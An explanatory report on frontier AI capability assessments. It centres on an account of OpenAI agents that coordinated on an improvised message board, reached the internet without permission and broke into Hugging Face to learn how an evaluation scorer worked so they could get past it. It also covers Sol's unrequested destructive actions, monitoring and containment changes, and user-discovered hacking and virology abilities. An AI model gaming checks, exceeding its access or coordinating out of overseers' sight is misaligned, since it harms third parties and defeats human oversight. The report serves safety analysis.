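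Outside testers found Sol more capable than GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous model, but also found clear limits. In AISI's simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", Sol completed the attack in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak defences, if someone had already given it a way in and told it to attack. Irregular reported that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges on current software and hardware. Sol found new flaws in widely used systems but struggled against hardened targets.

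A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for hacking if it can either exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened systems or carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. VulnLMP was the only test OpenAI listed for this level, and it mainly measures the first ability. OpenAI's evidence on the second came mostly from the outside testers' simulated attacks, and AISI warned that its test networks were much smaller and simpler than real ones. The assessment therefore had the least evidence about the kind of attack that OpenAI's models carried out that same week.

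### Nine days from break-in to discovery

The first signs appeared in May, when AI agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software service during training, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. On 26 May, some of them used the same service to reach the internet without permission. An internal team noticed in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know how much the agents were communicating, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

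| Date in 2026 | GPT-5.6's rating and release | Tests and intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Preview period | Agents in a hacking test gain administrator control of the internal service |
| 27 June | OpenAI updates some charts in the card | A security alert leads staff to the test, but they advise that it need not stop |
| 5–7 July | | OpenAI opens a security incident, repairs the service and restarts its hacking tests |
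| 8 July | | Agents reach the internet again |
| 9 July | OpenAI publishes the full card | Agents begin using outside services |
| 11–13 July | | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | | An alert at OpenAI prompts an investigation |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

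OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and saw a limited amount of internal data. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

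Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The June takeover is also relevant to the rating, because the agents exploited an unknown flaw in another company's product. OpenAI reported the flaw to that company on 6 July, three days before it published the full card. The card covers only GPT-5.6 and does not mention the episode, which involved an unreleased research model.

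OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work on its premises for a total of six days. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents used the improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

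The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can build attacks from known software flaws. Within hours they found a way to produce the expected answers without doing the work, but judged that the automatic scorer might reject those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could get past it. OpenAI later found that its own version of the scorer did not check how a model had obtained an answer, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

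OpenAI limited the outside investigation to 7–13 July. The account of what its staff knew in May and June is therefore the company's own.

### The argument that OpenAI's models had reached Critical

Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, several critics argued that its models appeared to have crossed Critical, the company's highest threshold (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). Nathan Calvin of Encode AI thought it looked "awfully like" the internal model met the Critical definition. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project reached the same conclusion from a plain reading of the definition, because the models had worked on their own for days and combined several unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether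 the models had met the threshold.

A month later, OpenAI's technical report strengthened their argument. The company wrote that the incident had demonstrated that autonomous agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments". On 9 July, it had written that Sol and Terra could not do something very close to this. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, but they chose Hugging Face as a target and planned the attack without anyone suggesting either. This resembles the second way of reaching Critical, which is to carry out a novel attack when given a broad goal.

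Johnson also saw room for doubt. The phrase "all severity levels" might require the most serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. On 19 July agents gained that kind of control over a machine at OpenAI, but by adapting an attack on a flaw that was already public. The first definition also requires success against "many" hardened systems, and Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research network are only two organisations.

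Neither phrase appears in the second definition, where the dispute is over whether the target was "hardened". OpenAI's High threshold covers whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, and Critical covers novel attacks on "hardened" ones, so much of the difference between them is the word "reasonably". The agents used login credentials found on the public internet, which suggests that part of the defence was weak. But they also needed unknown flaws, which even a careful company could not have repaired. On balance, the agents together probably met the second definition, or came very close.

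### Was it Sol?

OpenAI's July disclosure attributed the intrusion to a combination of Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" (OpenAI, 2026). Its August report attributed it mostly to the other model, a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. That model was similar in scale to Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be especially persistent and to work with other agents.

Sol's part was smaller. One Sol agent repeated an attack that other agents had already worked out, and ran code on a different Hugging Face server. It then tried to gain wider access and failed. Other Sol agents copied small amounts of private data and used the message board. Repeating a shared attack takes skill, but it doesn't show that an agent could have devised the attack. The intrusion therefore does not prove that Sol, the only one of the two models that the card rated, could have done it alone.

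OpenAI had also switched off some protections and made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests, so that it could measure what they could do without safeguards. This matters when judging the risk from the product, but it is a poor defence of the rating, because a capability assessment is supposed to measure what a model can do without its safeguards.

The number of agents is a better reason for doubt. Suppose a single agent has a 0.5% chance of finding a way into a system. A test with ten independent agents would have about a 5% chance of recording at least one success, while a test with 700 would have about a 97% chance. Sharing findings makes the difference larger, because each agent can build on what the others have found. OpenAI thought the message board let the agents achieve far more than one could alone. OpenAI had also let some of them reason for much longer than its products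 allow.

Neither part of the Critical definition limits the number of copies of the model, though. An attacker with enough money could run hundreds of agents and give them a proper way to communicate. If that is a realistic way to use a model, a test of isolated agents leaves an elicitation gap. OpenAI had not ignored this possibility, since VulnLMP allowed many parallel lines of investigation, but that test took place in a controlled research set-up with supervisors who redirected the work.

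The assessment of Sol looks incomplete, but there is not enough evidence to call it mistaken. To settle this, OpenAI would have to test a large group of Sol agents, without the research model's help, against a realistic copy of a company's network. The evidence against the research model is much stronger, but OpenAI has not published a rating for it. On 28 July the company promised to take its findings to its internal safety group and a board committee under the Preparedness Framework. On 1 September OpenAI called Astra, which had no part in the intrusion, the first model it had designated Critical, so it had evidently not given that designation to either of the two models that broke into Hugging Face.

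The missing rating mattered less in practice because OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July and restricted access to its files. But outsiders would have learned from a public finding whether a real intrusion of this kind counts as Critical.

### Would the usual safeguards have stopped the agents?

Based on tests it ran after the incident, OpenAI said in September that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented it. In one test, the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. In another, a second AI model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in each run that OpenAI examined.

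The claim is plausible, since the evaluation lacked several layers of protection that apply to customer use. But OpenAI called some of these experiments preliminary and designed them after learning what had gone wrong. It also said that its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it was referring to the system as it was in late August, after OpenAI had made it better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

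Safeguards that keep agents within bounds may also be less effective against a person who wants to misuse the agents. Before launch, AISI found ways around GPT-5.6's hacking safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the weaknesses AISI reported, but AISI expected to find more. If Sol's underlying ability was greater than the card suggested, those weaknesses were more serious.

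The claim does not support the rating, because good safeguards can make a very dangerous model acceptable to release without making it less capable. It does draw attention to a different failure, which is that OpenAI had protections that might have worked but did not use them where the danger arose.

### Did the benchmarks already show it?

The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Epoch AI argued that the models' ability should not have surprised anyone, even if the details of the attack were hard to predict. It counted at least three previously unknown flaws in the attack chain. Sol could already take over AISI's simulated network, a task that would have taken human experts several working days, and it had found unknown flaws in real products during Irregular's tests. Many of the tests also required a model to combine several attacks to gain increasing access, as the agents did in July.

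Epoch AI's article does not discuss OpenAI's thresholds, but if it is right, the information needed for a higher rating was available before the intrusion, much of it in OpenAI's system card. That would mean OpenAI misinterpreted the results it had, and better tests would not have helped much.

The AISI and Irregular results don't quite show that Sol should have been rated Critical. AISI's conclusion applied to weakly defended networks where the attacker already had a way in, whereas the agents had to find their own way into Hugging Face, which had people watching for intruders. Irregular's results were mixed. It judged Sol about equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger, and GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws that Sol found. If those results required a Critical rating for Sol, GPT-5.5 might have needed one too.

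The benchmarks did give OpenAI good reason to say that it could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-5.6, the position it took on Astra four weeks later. Instead, it treated GPT-5.6's failure to produce a complete attack in VulnLMP as evidence that the model was below the Critical threshold. Yet OpenAI also warned in the card that all its evaluations gave only a lower bound on what the models could do. Failing such a test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, especially when other tests are nearing saturation.

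The benchmarks also didn't measure how the models would use their ability. OpenAI warned elsewhere in its card that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user had asked for. Sol once ran a destructive clean-up on three virtual machines that the user had not named, and in another case it used login credentials without permission. METR could not get a reliable time horizon for Sol because the model cheated so often. All these findings were public by 9 July, but the hacking rating covered only ability. The agents at Hugging Face became dangerous because they were persistent and willing to break the rules as well as very capable.

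### Harm during the test itself

OpenAI was running the evaluation to measure the research model's hacking ability, but the evaluation also gave the model a chance to do damage.

A plan that ties assessment deadlines to public release sets no deadline for a model used only internally. Sol's release date was close to the events, but the research model had no release date because OpenAI intended it only for a small number of its own staff. A company could run such a model for months without having to finish its assessment.

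OpenAI's framework addressed the danger in principle, by requiring safeguards for Critical models during development as well as before release. But the company had to test the model before it could rate it Critical, and the test itself needed those safeguards. Anyone measuring an unknown hacking ability should therefore contain the model before testing begins, as though it had already reached the highest level.

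Even if OpenAI was right to rate the models High, it may have fallen short of its own rules on safeguards. In its February dispute with the Midas Project, OpenAI argued that a High model needs safeguards against its own misconduct only if it can work independently for long periods. Johnson argued in July that the models that attacked Hugging Face could clearly do so. OpenAI monitored many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the intrusion occurred.

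Staff use can also reveal problems that formal tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access to it, then used those failures to build new tests.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes a case at Meta in which an unfinished model hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company set up the test incorrectly. Giving a model to outside testers before release can therefore also endanger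 their computers.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began stopping the hacking test on 19 July and blocked it completely the next day. It also paused other research in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided job by job what could restart. In August it announced the two-week halt to some reinforcement learning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that both the Hugging Face intrusion and Astra's possible Critical rating had contributed to the new safeguards.

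OpenAI then extended its monitoring to the kind of work it had left uncovered. It now requires monitoring for any reinforcement learning or evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. It also planned to check the behaviour of models it uses only internally, including those it will never release.

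Containment failed again when a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and testing. The company had its strongest models attack these environments to find weaknesses.

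OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides the protections into three stages: research, use by staff and release to outsiders. A model now needs one review before staff can use it and another before its release to outsiders. OpenAI trains frontier models without a live internet connection. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, and that a stop order halts research models' output within 35 seconds.

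On 27 June, staff saw the alert, traced it to the hacking test and advised letting the test continue, so a faster stop would not have helped. Another change from August addresses that decision more directly. When monitors raise one of the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they cannot.

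## Which capabilities did outside users find first?

OpenAI learned from an accident how far its agents could get into another company's systems. More often, developers learn what their models can do from customers, researchers and hobbyists, who try them on problems that test teams did not include. Such a discovery does not always mean the assessment missed something, because the developer may have known about the ability without publishing it, or the ability may have appeared only when somebody built better software around the model.

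### Chess and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct

OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model for following written instructions, on 18 September 2023. A user posted the same day that it could play chess, and another user reproduced the result within four hours. The first user had earlier tried to build a chess program on GPT-4 and failed completely, even with long prompts and descriptions of the board.

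Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, gave the new model the written record of a game and had it predict the next move. It made no illegal moves in several thousand. It also played well in positions that had never appeared online, so it was not just repeating known games. GPT-4 could not finish a game against Carlini without making illegal moves. *Debunking the Chessboard* rated the new model at about 1750 Elo, roughly the level of a good club player, based on hundreds of games against chess programs.

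The model's chess skill depended heavily on how the tester presented the game. Carlini found that it solved only about half as many puzzles from real games when he replaced the moves leading up to each position with absurd but legal ones. The model predicts what comes next in a game record, so absurd moves may lead it to predict the play of weak players, or may simply confuse it. Outsiders also underestimated the skill. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* argued that people underrated ChatGPT's chess and estimated its rating at about 1000 Elo, but a note its author added later called even this too low.

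OpenAI may have known more than it had published. Willison quotes a December 2023 paper in which the company disclosed that GPT-4's training data included chess games only from players rated 1800 or higher, so someone at OpenAI had selected the games by quality. This does not show that anyone tested the September model at chess before its release.

### GPT-4 and 15 published flaws

A more serious case began when OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card* reported that outside security experts had found that the model could explain some software flaws but "performed poorly at building exploits" for them. OpenAI also judged that GPT-4 was no better than existing tools for exploiting flaws.

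Thirteen months later, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reported that GPT-4 had exploited 13 of 15 real "one-day" flaws, or 87%. One-day flaws are already public but not yet repaired on some systems. The researchers gave the model the official description of each flaw, a terminal, a web browser and web search, in a scaffold of only 91 lines of code. They counted a flaw as exploited if at least one of five attempts worked. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time. GPT-3.5 and eight openly available models exploited none.

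Without the descriptions, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five.

The researchers tested a later version of GPT-4 than OpenAI's experts did. That version had a knowledge cutoff of 6 November 2023, more than a year after OpenAI finished training the original. The delay was 13 months from GPT-4's first release, but at most about five months from the release of the version in the study. OpenAI had named the limited amount of text GPT-4 could take in at once as one of its main weaknesses in hacking, and later versions could take in much more.

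The same month, the security researcher Chris Rohlf made a more fundamental objection, that the agent could search the web and might have copied existing exploits. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, found simple public exploits for 11 of the flaws, each linked from the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 one of the official descriptions without web access, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploit contained. Rohlf also thought 15 cases were too few, and noted that nobody could check the result because Fang and colleagues had released no prompts, code or model outputs. They had withheld their prompt at OpenAI's request.

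Fang and colleagues had stressed that 11 of the flaws became public after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, and that GPT-4 exploited nine of them. This makes it unlikely that it remembered the answers from training, but it could still have looked them up. Such look-ups can raise scores a lot. OpenAI found that deep research's success rate on professional-level hacking challenges fell from 29.6% to 17.7% without them.

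Rohlf was right that the study did not show GPT-4 writing exploits by itself, so it does not contradict what OpenAI's experts found in 2023. The study is stronger evidence that GPT-4 could automate known attacks cheaply. Fang and colleagues estimated $8.80 per successful exploit, against $25 for a human expert. That matters to anyone slow to install security patches, even if the agent copies its attacks rather than writing them.

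Better scaffolds soon improved the results. Fang and colleagues had noticed that their agent tended to pick one kind of attack and stick with it. In June 2024, several of the same researchers tested a team of agents instead. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) found that the team did up to 4.3 times as well as earlier agent set-ups on 14 real flaws. Rohlf's main objection also no longer applied to later models. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan) describes agents that built working exploits for a flaw with no public exploit to copy, mostly in less than an hour.

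### A virology test that most experts failed

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) tests the ability to work out what has probably gone wrong in a laboratory experiment with viruses. Its questions cover practical knowledge that is hard to find online and that scientists often pass on in person. The nonprofit SecureBio developed it with researchers from the Center for AI Safety, MIT and the Brazilian university UFABC. They published their results on 22 April 2025, according to the OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025).

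Chow reported in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and that nearly every model did better. eWeek reported that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the experts. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, scored 38.6%.

| Model | Release | VCT score | What the developer had published |
|---|---|---|---|
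| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 26.9% | Basic safeguards (ASL-2) were enough |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 33.6% | ASL-2 again |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 37.6% | A short model card on 16 April |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 43.8% | Above the human average on similar questions, but below High |

The news about o3's virology ability came six days after the model's release and added little to what OpenAI had already disclosed. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reported results on 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio. In a format with one correct answer per question, people averaged 40% and every OpenAI model tested scored higher, including GPT-4o, whose biological risk OpenAI had rated low in August 2024. The company had reported much the same in its deep research card in February 2025. The public therefore could not learn that GPT-4o beat the average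 expert on such questions until nine months after its launch.

The delay at Anthropic was about as long. The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above the expert average in June 2024. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) reported that Claude had gone from below the level of leading virologists on the VCT to comfortably above it within a year. Anthropic still judged its models to be below its danger threshold, partly because the best weapon plan a novice produced with Claude's help contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

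Chow reports that the outside researchers sent these results to the main AI companies months before they appeared in the news. xAI cited the work in February, when it wrote that it might add virology safeguards to later versions of Grok. OpenAI told Chow that it had added new protections to o3 and o4-mini. Some developers had thus responded before the public knew about the gap in their tests. This is close to how an early-warning system should work, but the models were already on sale.

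The VCT also gave useful results when many older tests no longer could. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, models had quickly reached near-perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of this kind, but not on the VCT. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the top score on the VCT's text-only questions had more than quadrupled.

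Developers have since begun using the VCT routinely. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for 101 text-only questions, on which the model did about as well as human experts. *Beam Model Technical Report* also uses only the text questions, leaving out the 172 that need images, so neither result is directly comparable with results on the full test. SecureBio now tests some models before launch. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio judged that Sol gave experts meaningful help with work that could also be misused, though a person still had to contribute. High VCT scores do not prove that a model can help novices in a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues detected no such benefit.

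Outsiders sometimes discover an ability in a developer's own published numbers. OpenAI reported that o1-preview had scored 81% on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but gave no human score for comparison. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* found a human score in the original study of the test, where experts using Google had scored about 79%.

### Attackers with Claude Code

Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets its models write and run software, as a preview in February 2025 and made it generally available that May. In August the company disclosed that a criminal had used it to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November it disclosed a larger case, which it had detected in mid-September. A group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 targets and broken into a small number of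 them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The model sometimes invented findings, so the attackers had to check its results.

Anthropic had already described part of this ability in its March post. Its models could not attack a realistic network of about 50 computers by themselves. But when researchers gave them a special set of tools, Claude and other models could follow simple instructions to imitate a well-known theft of personal data. Anthropic warned that better models might soon not need such tools.

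Six months later, attackers were using a scaffold they had built themselves on real targets. They had also got around the model's restrictions, which was a failure of safeguards rather than of assessment. Anthropic knew that a suitable scaffold could make its model good at carrying out attacks, but it could not test the particular scaffold that somebody else would build. It learned how well the attackers' scaffold worked by monitoring its customers, after the attacks had begun.

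### A false conjecture and a list of old ciphers

The best-known surprises of 2026 were harmless. By July, a counterexample found with Claude Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if that determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, a second polynomial map can undo the first.

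A counterexample is a map that meets the conjecture's condition but cannot be undone, because it sends two different points to the same place. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that this counterexample can be verified extremely quickly, but a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

Fable 5 had gone on sale on 9 June, so the delay was roughly a month, and the model was unavailable for part of that time. Most mathematics benchmarks use problems whose answers the testers already know, so a high score doesn't show whether a model can settle an open question. It is less certain in this case that outsiders were first, because Anthropic employs mathematicians who do research with its models.

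The ciphers are a clearer example. In October, AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* reported that people using general-purpose models had solved dozens of historical ciphers that autumn. Using GPT-6 Astra, an engineer named Carter Church took six hours to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. The solutions began within two weeks of OpenAI releasing Astra on 3 September.

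Tomokiyo's list happened to be a very good test. Someone with no stake in the result had chosen the problems, models had no published solutions to look up, and a correct solution is usually easy to recognize because it produces readable text. But the dates show only when people began to succeed, and older models might have solved some of the same ciphers if enough people had tried.

### How should these discoveries be sorted?

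When a user finds an ability first, the developer may not have known about it, or may have known and not published it. A new scaffold may have created the ability, or nobody may have thought to test for it. More than one of these explanations can apply, and outsiders usually cannot see what a company's staff knew.

| Case | Delay | Likely explanation | Did safety plans cover the field? |
|---|---|---|---|
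| Chess (GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct) | Less than a day | Nobody tested for it, or OpenAI knew and did not publish | No |
| Published flaws (GPT-4) | 13 months from first release, at most 5 from the version tested | New scaffold with web search | Yes |
| Virology questions (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | About 9 months | No suitable test at release, then known privately before publication | Yes |
| Attacks with Claude Code | 6 months from preview to the first disclosure, 9 to the second | New scaffold around a partly known ability | Partly, since Anthropic studied hacking but set no threshold |
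| Jacobian conjecture (Fable 5) | About 1 month | Nobody tested for it | No |
| Historical ciphers (GPT-6 Astra and others) | Less than 2 weeks from Astra's release | Nobody tested for it | No |

None of the six clearly belongs under "unknown to the developer". The best evidence for that would be a system card in which the developer ruled out something users then did with the same model. GPT-4's card comes closest, but the later study used a newer version and a tool that could find ready-made answers.

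What a developer should change depends on why outside users found the ability first. If nobody tested for it, the developer needs a wider range of tests. If a scaffold created it, the developer needs to keep testing after release, because the best scaffold may not exist at launch. If the developer already knew about it, the remedy is to publish sooner, and more testing would not help.

### Why do users find things that testers miss?

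Users make far more attempts than any test team. Suppose one conversation in a million would reveal a certain ability. A team that tries 10,000 varied prompts would have about a 1% chance of seeing it. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If a tenth of them each had one conversation with a new model in its first week, about 70 would see the ability.

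The variety of tasks users try probably matters more than the number of attempts. A test team has to think of each task, find the correct answer and write a scoring method, and no company could afford to employ an expert in every hobby its users have. Users bring tasks they already understand and can often judge the result themselves. A chess player notices an illegal move, and a cipher enthusiast knows which encrypted letters nobody has deciphered.

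OpenAI openly relies on users to discover what its models can do. In the deep research system card, it wrote that monitoring how people use its models improves its understanding of their capabilities. When it launched GPT-4.5, OpenAI said it was still exploring what the model could do and was eager to see people use it in ways it "might not have expected". This approach is sensible for harmless capabilities, but it means discovering dangerous ones after release.

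Users are also least effective at finding the most dangerous capabilities. Few people try to make a weapon, filters block many of those who ask, and people without a laboratory cannot tell whether the advice would work. Those who do find a dangerous use have good reason to keep it secret. Professional testers, who have unfiltered models and larger computing budgets, search a narrow range of capabilities more thoroughly than users, who cover a wide range unevenly.

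### What a harmless surprise can show

Even harmless discoveries are evidence of how much the tests covered. If users report 20 notable abilities in a new model and the developer had already recorded 15 of them, its tests had found about 75% of the abilities that users tend to notice. The figure would probably be higher for weapons and hacking, because developers look hardest there, so the missed ciphers don't show that OpenAI missed the same share of dangerous abilities.

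The reason a skill was missed can apply to dangerous skills more directly than the rate of misses. The chess case showed that a model might have a skill that appears only when the request is in the right format, and that a version trained for conversation might hide it. A dangerous skill could be hidden in the same way, and this is one source of the elicitation gap. The Jacobian counterexample showed the weakness of relying on questions with known answers, which is also a problem for anyone testing whether a model could devise a new kind of weapon.

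Breaking old ciphers is little evidence that a model could break modern encryption, which is designed to withstand far stronger methods. It does show that the model can keep working for hours on a puzzle with no known solution, which is useful in hacking.

### How many of the six did a safety plan cover?

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) finds that nearly all published safety plans set thresholds for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Three of the six cases fall in those fields: GPT-4's use of published security flaws, the virology questions and the attacks with Claude Code. OpenAI had no such plan when it released GPT-4, but its first, published in December 2023, covered hacking.

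Outsiders did not clearly show in any of the three cases that a model had crossed a threshold its developer had ruled out. Given Rohlf's objection, the GPT-4 result is not clear evidence of this. The virology scores were well above those of experts, but they measured answers to questions, while the thresholds concern real help with making a weapon. Anthropic had no hacking threshold for Claude Code to cross. The Claude Code attacks came closest to the kind of harm that safety plans exist to prevent. The public also had the clearest advance notice of them, in a post Anthropic published six months earlier.

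Six well-known cases cannot give a reliable rate, especially since attackers rarely announce what they find. But they suggest that users have surprised developers most in fields where nobody was looking for danger. In the fields the plans cover, outsiders have more often shown that an ability the developer had partly measured was easier to use, or further above human level, than the published account indicated.

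## How much warning did these episodes leave?

Most of the cases have dates good enough for counting the days between one event and the next.

| Interval | Case | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public warning to raised safeguards | Claude Opus 4 | February to May 2025 | About 3 months |
| First public warning to raised safeguards | ChatGPT agent | 25 February to July 2025 | Almost 5 months |
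| First public warning to raised safeguards | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | None |
| First public warning to raised safeguards | GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 December 2025 to 5 February 2026 | 57 days |
| Alarm to release | GPT-6 Astra | 7 August to 3 September 2026 | 27 days |
| First High rating for hacking to a possible Critical | GPT-5.3-Codex, then Astra | 5 February to 7 August 2026 | 183 days |
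| First internal use to announcement | Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February to 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| Break-in to the developer's discovery of it | GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model | 11 to 20 July 2026 | 9 days |
| Release to outside discovery | Chess (GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct) | 18 September 2023 | Less than a day |
| Release to outside discovery | Jacobian conjecture (Fable 5) | June to July 2026 | About 1 month |
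| Release to outside discovery | Published flaws (GPT-4) | March 2023 to April 2024 | 13 months |

An average of these intervals would not be meaningful, because a long interval is good in some rows and bad in others. The three months before Opus 4 gave Anthropic time to prepare. During the 13 months after GPT-4's release, there was little public information about what later versions could do with published flaws.

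The developer also controls some of these dates. OpenAI chose when Astra's 27 days ended, and Astra already had its hacking ability when they began, so the 27 days show how long OpenAI took to respond rather than how long it had before a danger appeared. The end date is also slightly imprecise. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, only a limited set of organisations got the model on launch day, and paying ChatGPT users got it over the next few days.

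The 183 days between OpenAI's first High rating for hacking and its first possible Critical rating come closest to a natural warning period. A company that treated the first as a warning of the second had six months to prepare. But both dates mark when OpenAI could no longer rule out that a model had reached that level, and models may have reached either level earlier. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face on 11 July already met the Critical definition, the interval was 156 days.

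### A simple model of warning time

A developer that wants to know its warning in advance can estimate it from four quantities:

W = (D − E) × T − I

W is the warning time. D is the number of doublings in a model's ability between the alert level, where the developer starts preparing, and the dangerous threshold. E is the elicitation gap, measured in doublings. T is the time one doubling takes, and I is the interval between tests.

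Suppose a developer decides that a model would be dangerous if it could complete hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and sets its alert at 10 hours. The threshold is two doublings above the alert. The developer's tests are weak, however, and a model that scores 10 hours can really manage 20. Only one doubling remains when the score reaches the alert level, and at four months per doubling that is four months. The developer tests every three months, so a model that passes the alert level the day after one test will go unnoticed until the next. This leaves one month:

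(2 − 1) × 4 − 3 = 1

Subtracting the whole interval assumes the longest possible delay. The average delay would be half as long, leaving two and a half months of warning, but a developer cannot know beforehand how long its delay will be.

The elicitation gap counts against the developer only because harm depends on what the model can really do. If the 40-hour figure were itself a score from the same weak tests, the gap would affect both levels equally and cancel out, as long as it stayed the same size. But AISI found that newer models gain more from large computing budgets, which suggests that the gap tends to grow.

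The resulting warning time still has to be long enough for the developer to respond. In this example, a developer that needs six weeks to build and check its safeguards would have a negative warning margin, even though its alert worked as designed.

### Which doubling time?

The example used four months as a convenient round number. Faisal reported that METR's latest estimate, in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, is about 3.6 months. Using that estimate cuts the warning in the example from a month to 18 days.

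Other estimates give very different answers. In January, METR (2026) published three doubling times from its revised tasks, each using a different start date for the trend. AISI, the UK institute, measured hacking separately. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon for hacking doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. The last column applies each estimate to the same example, with one usable doubling and a test every three months.

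| Estimate | Doubling time | Warning left |
|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2019 | 196 days | 105 days |
| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days | 40 days |
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | None (2 days late) |
| METR, November 2026 | About 110 days | 18 days |
| AISI, hacking, November 2025 | 8 months | 5 months |
| AISI, hacking, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 1.7 months |

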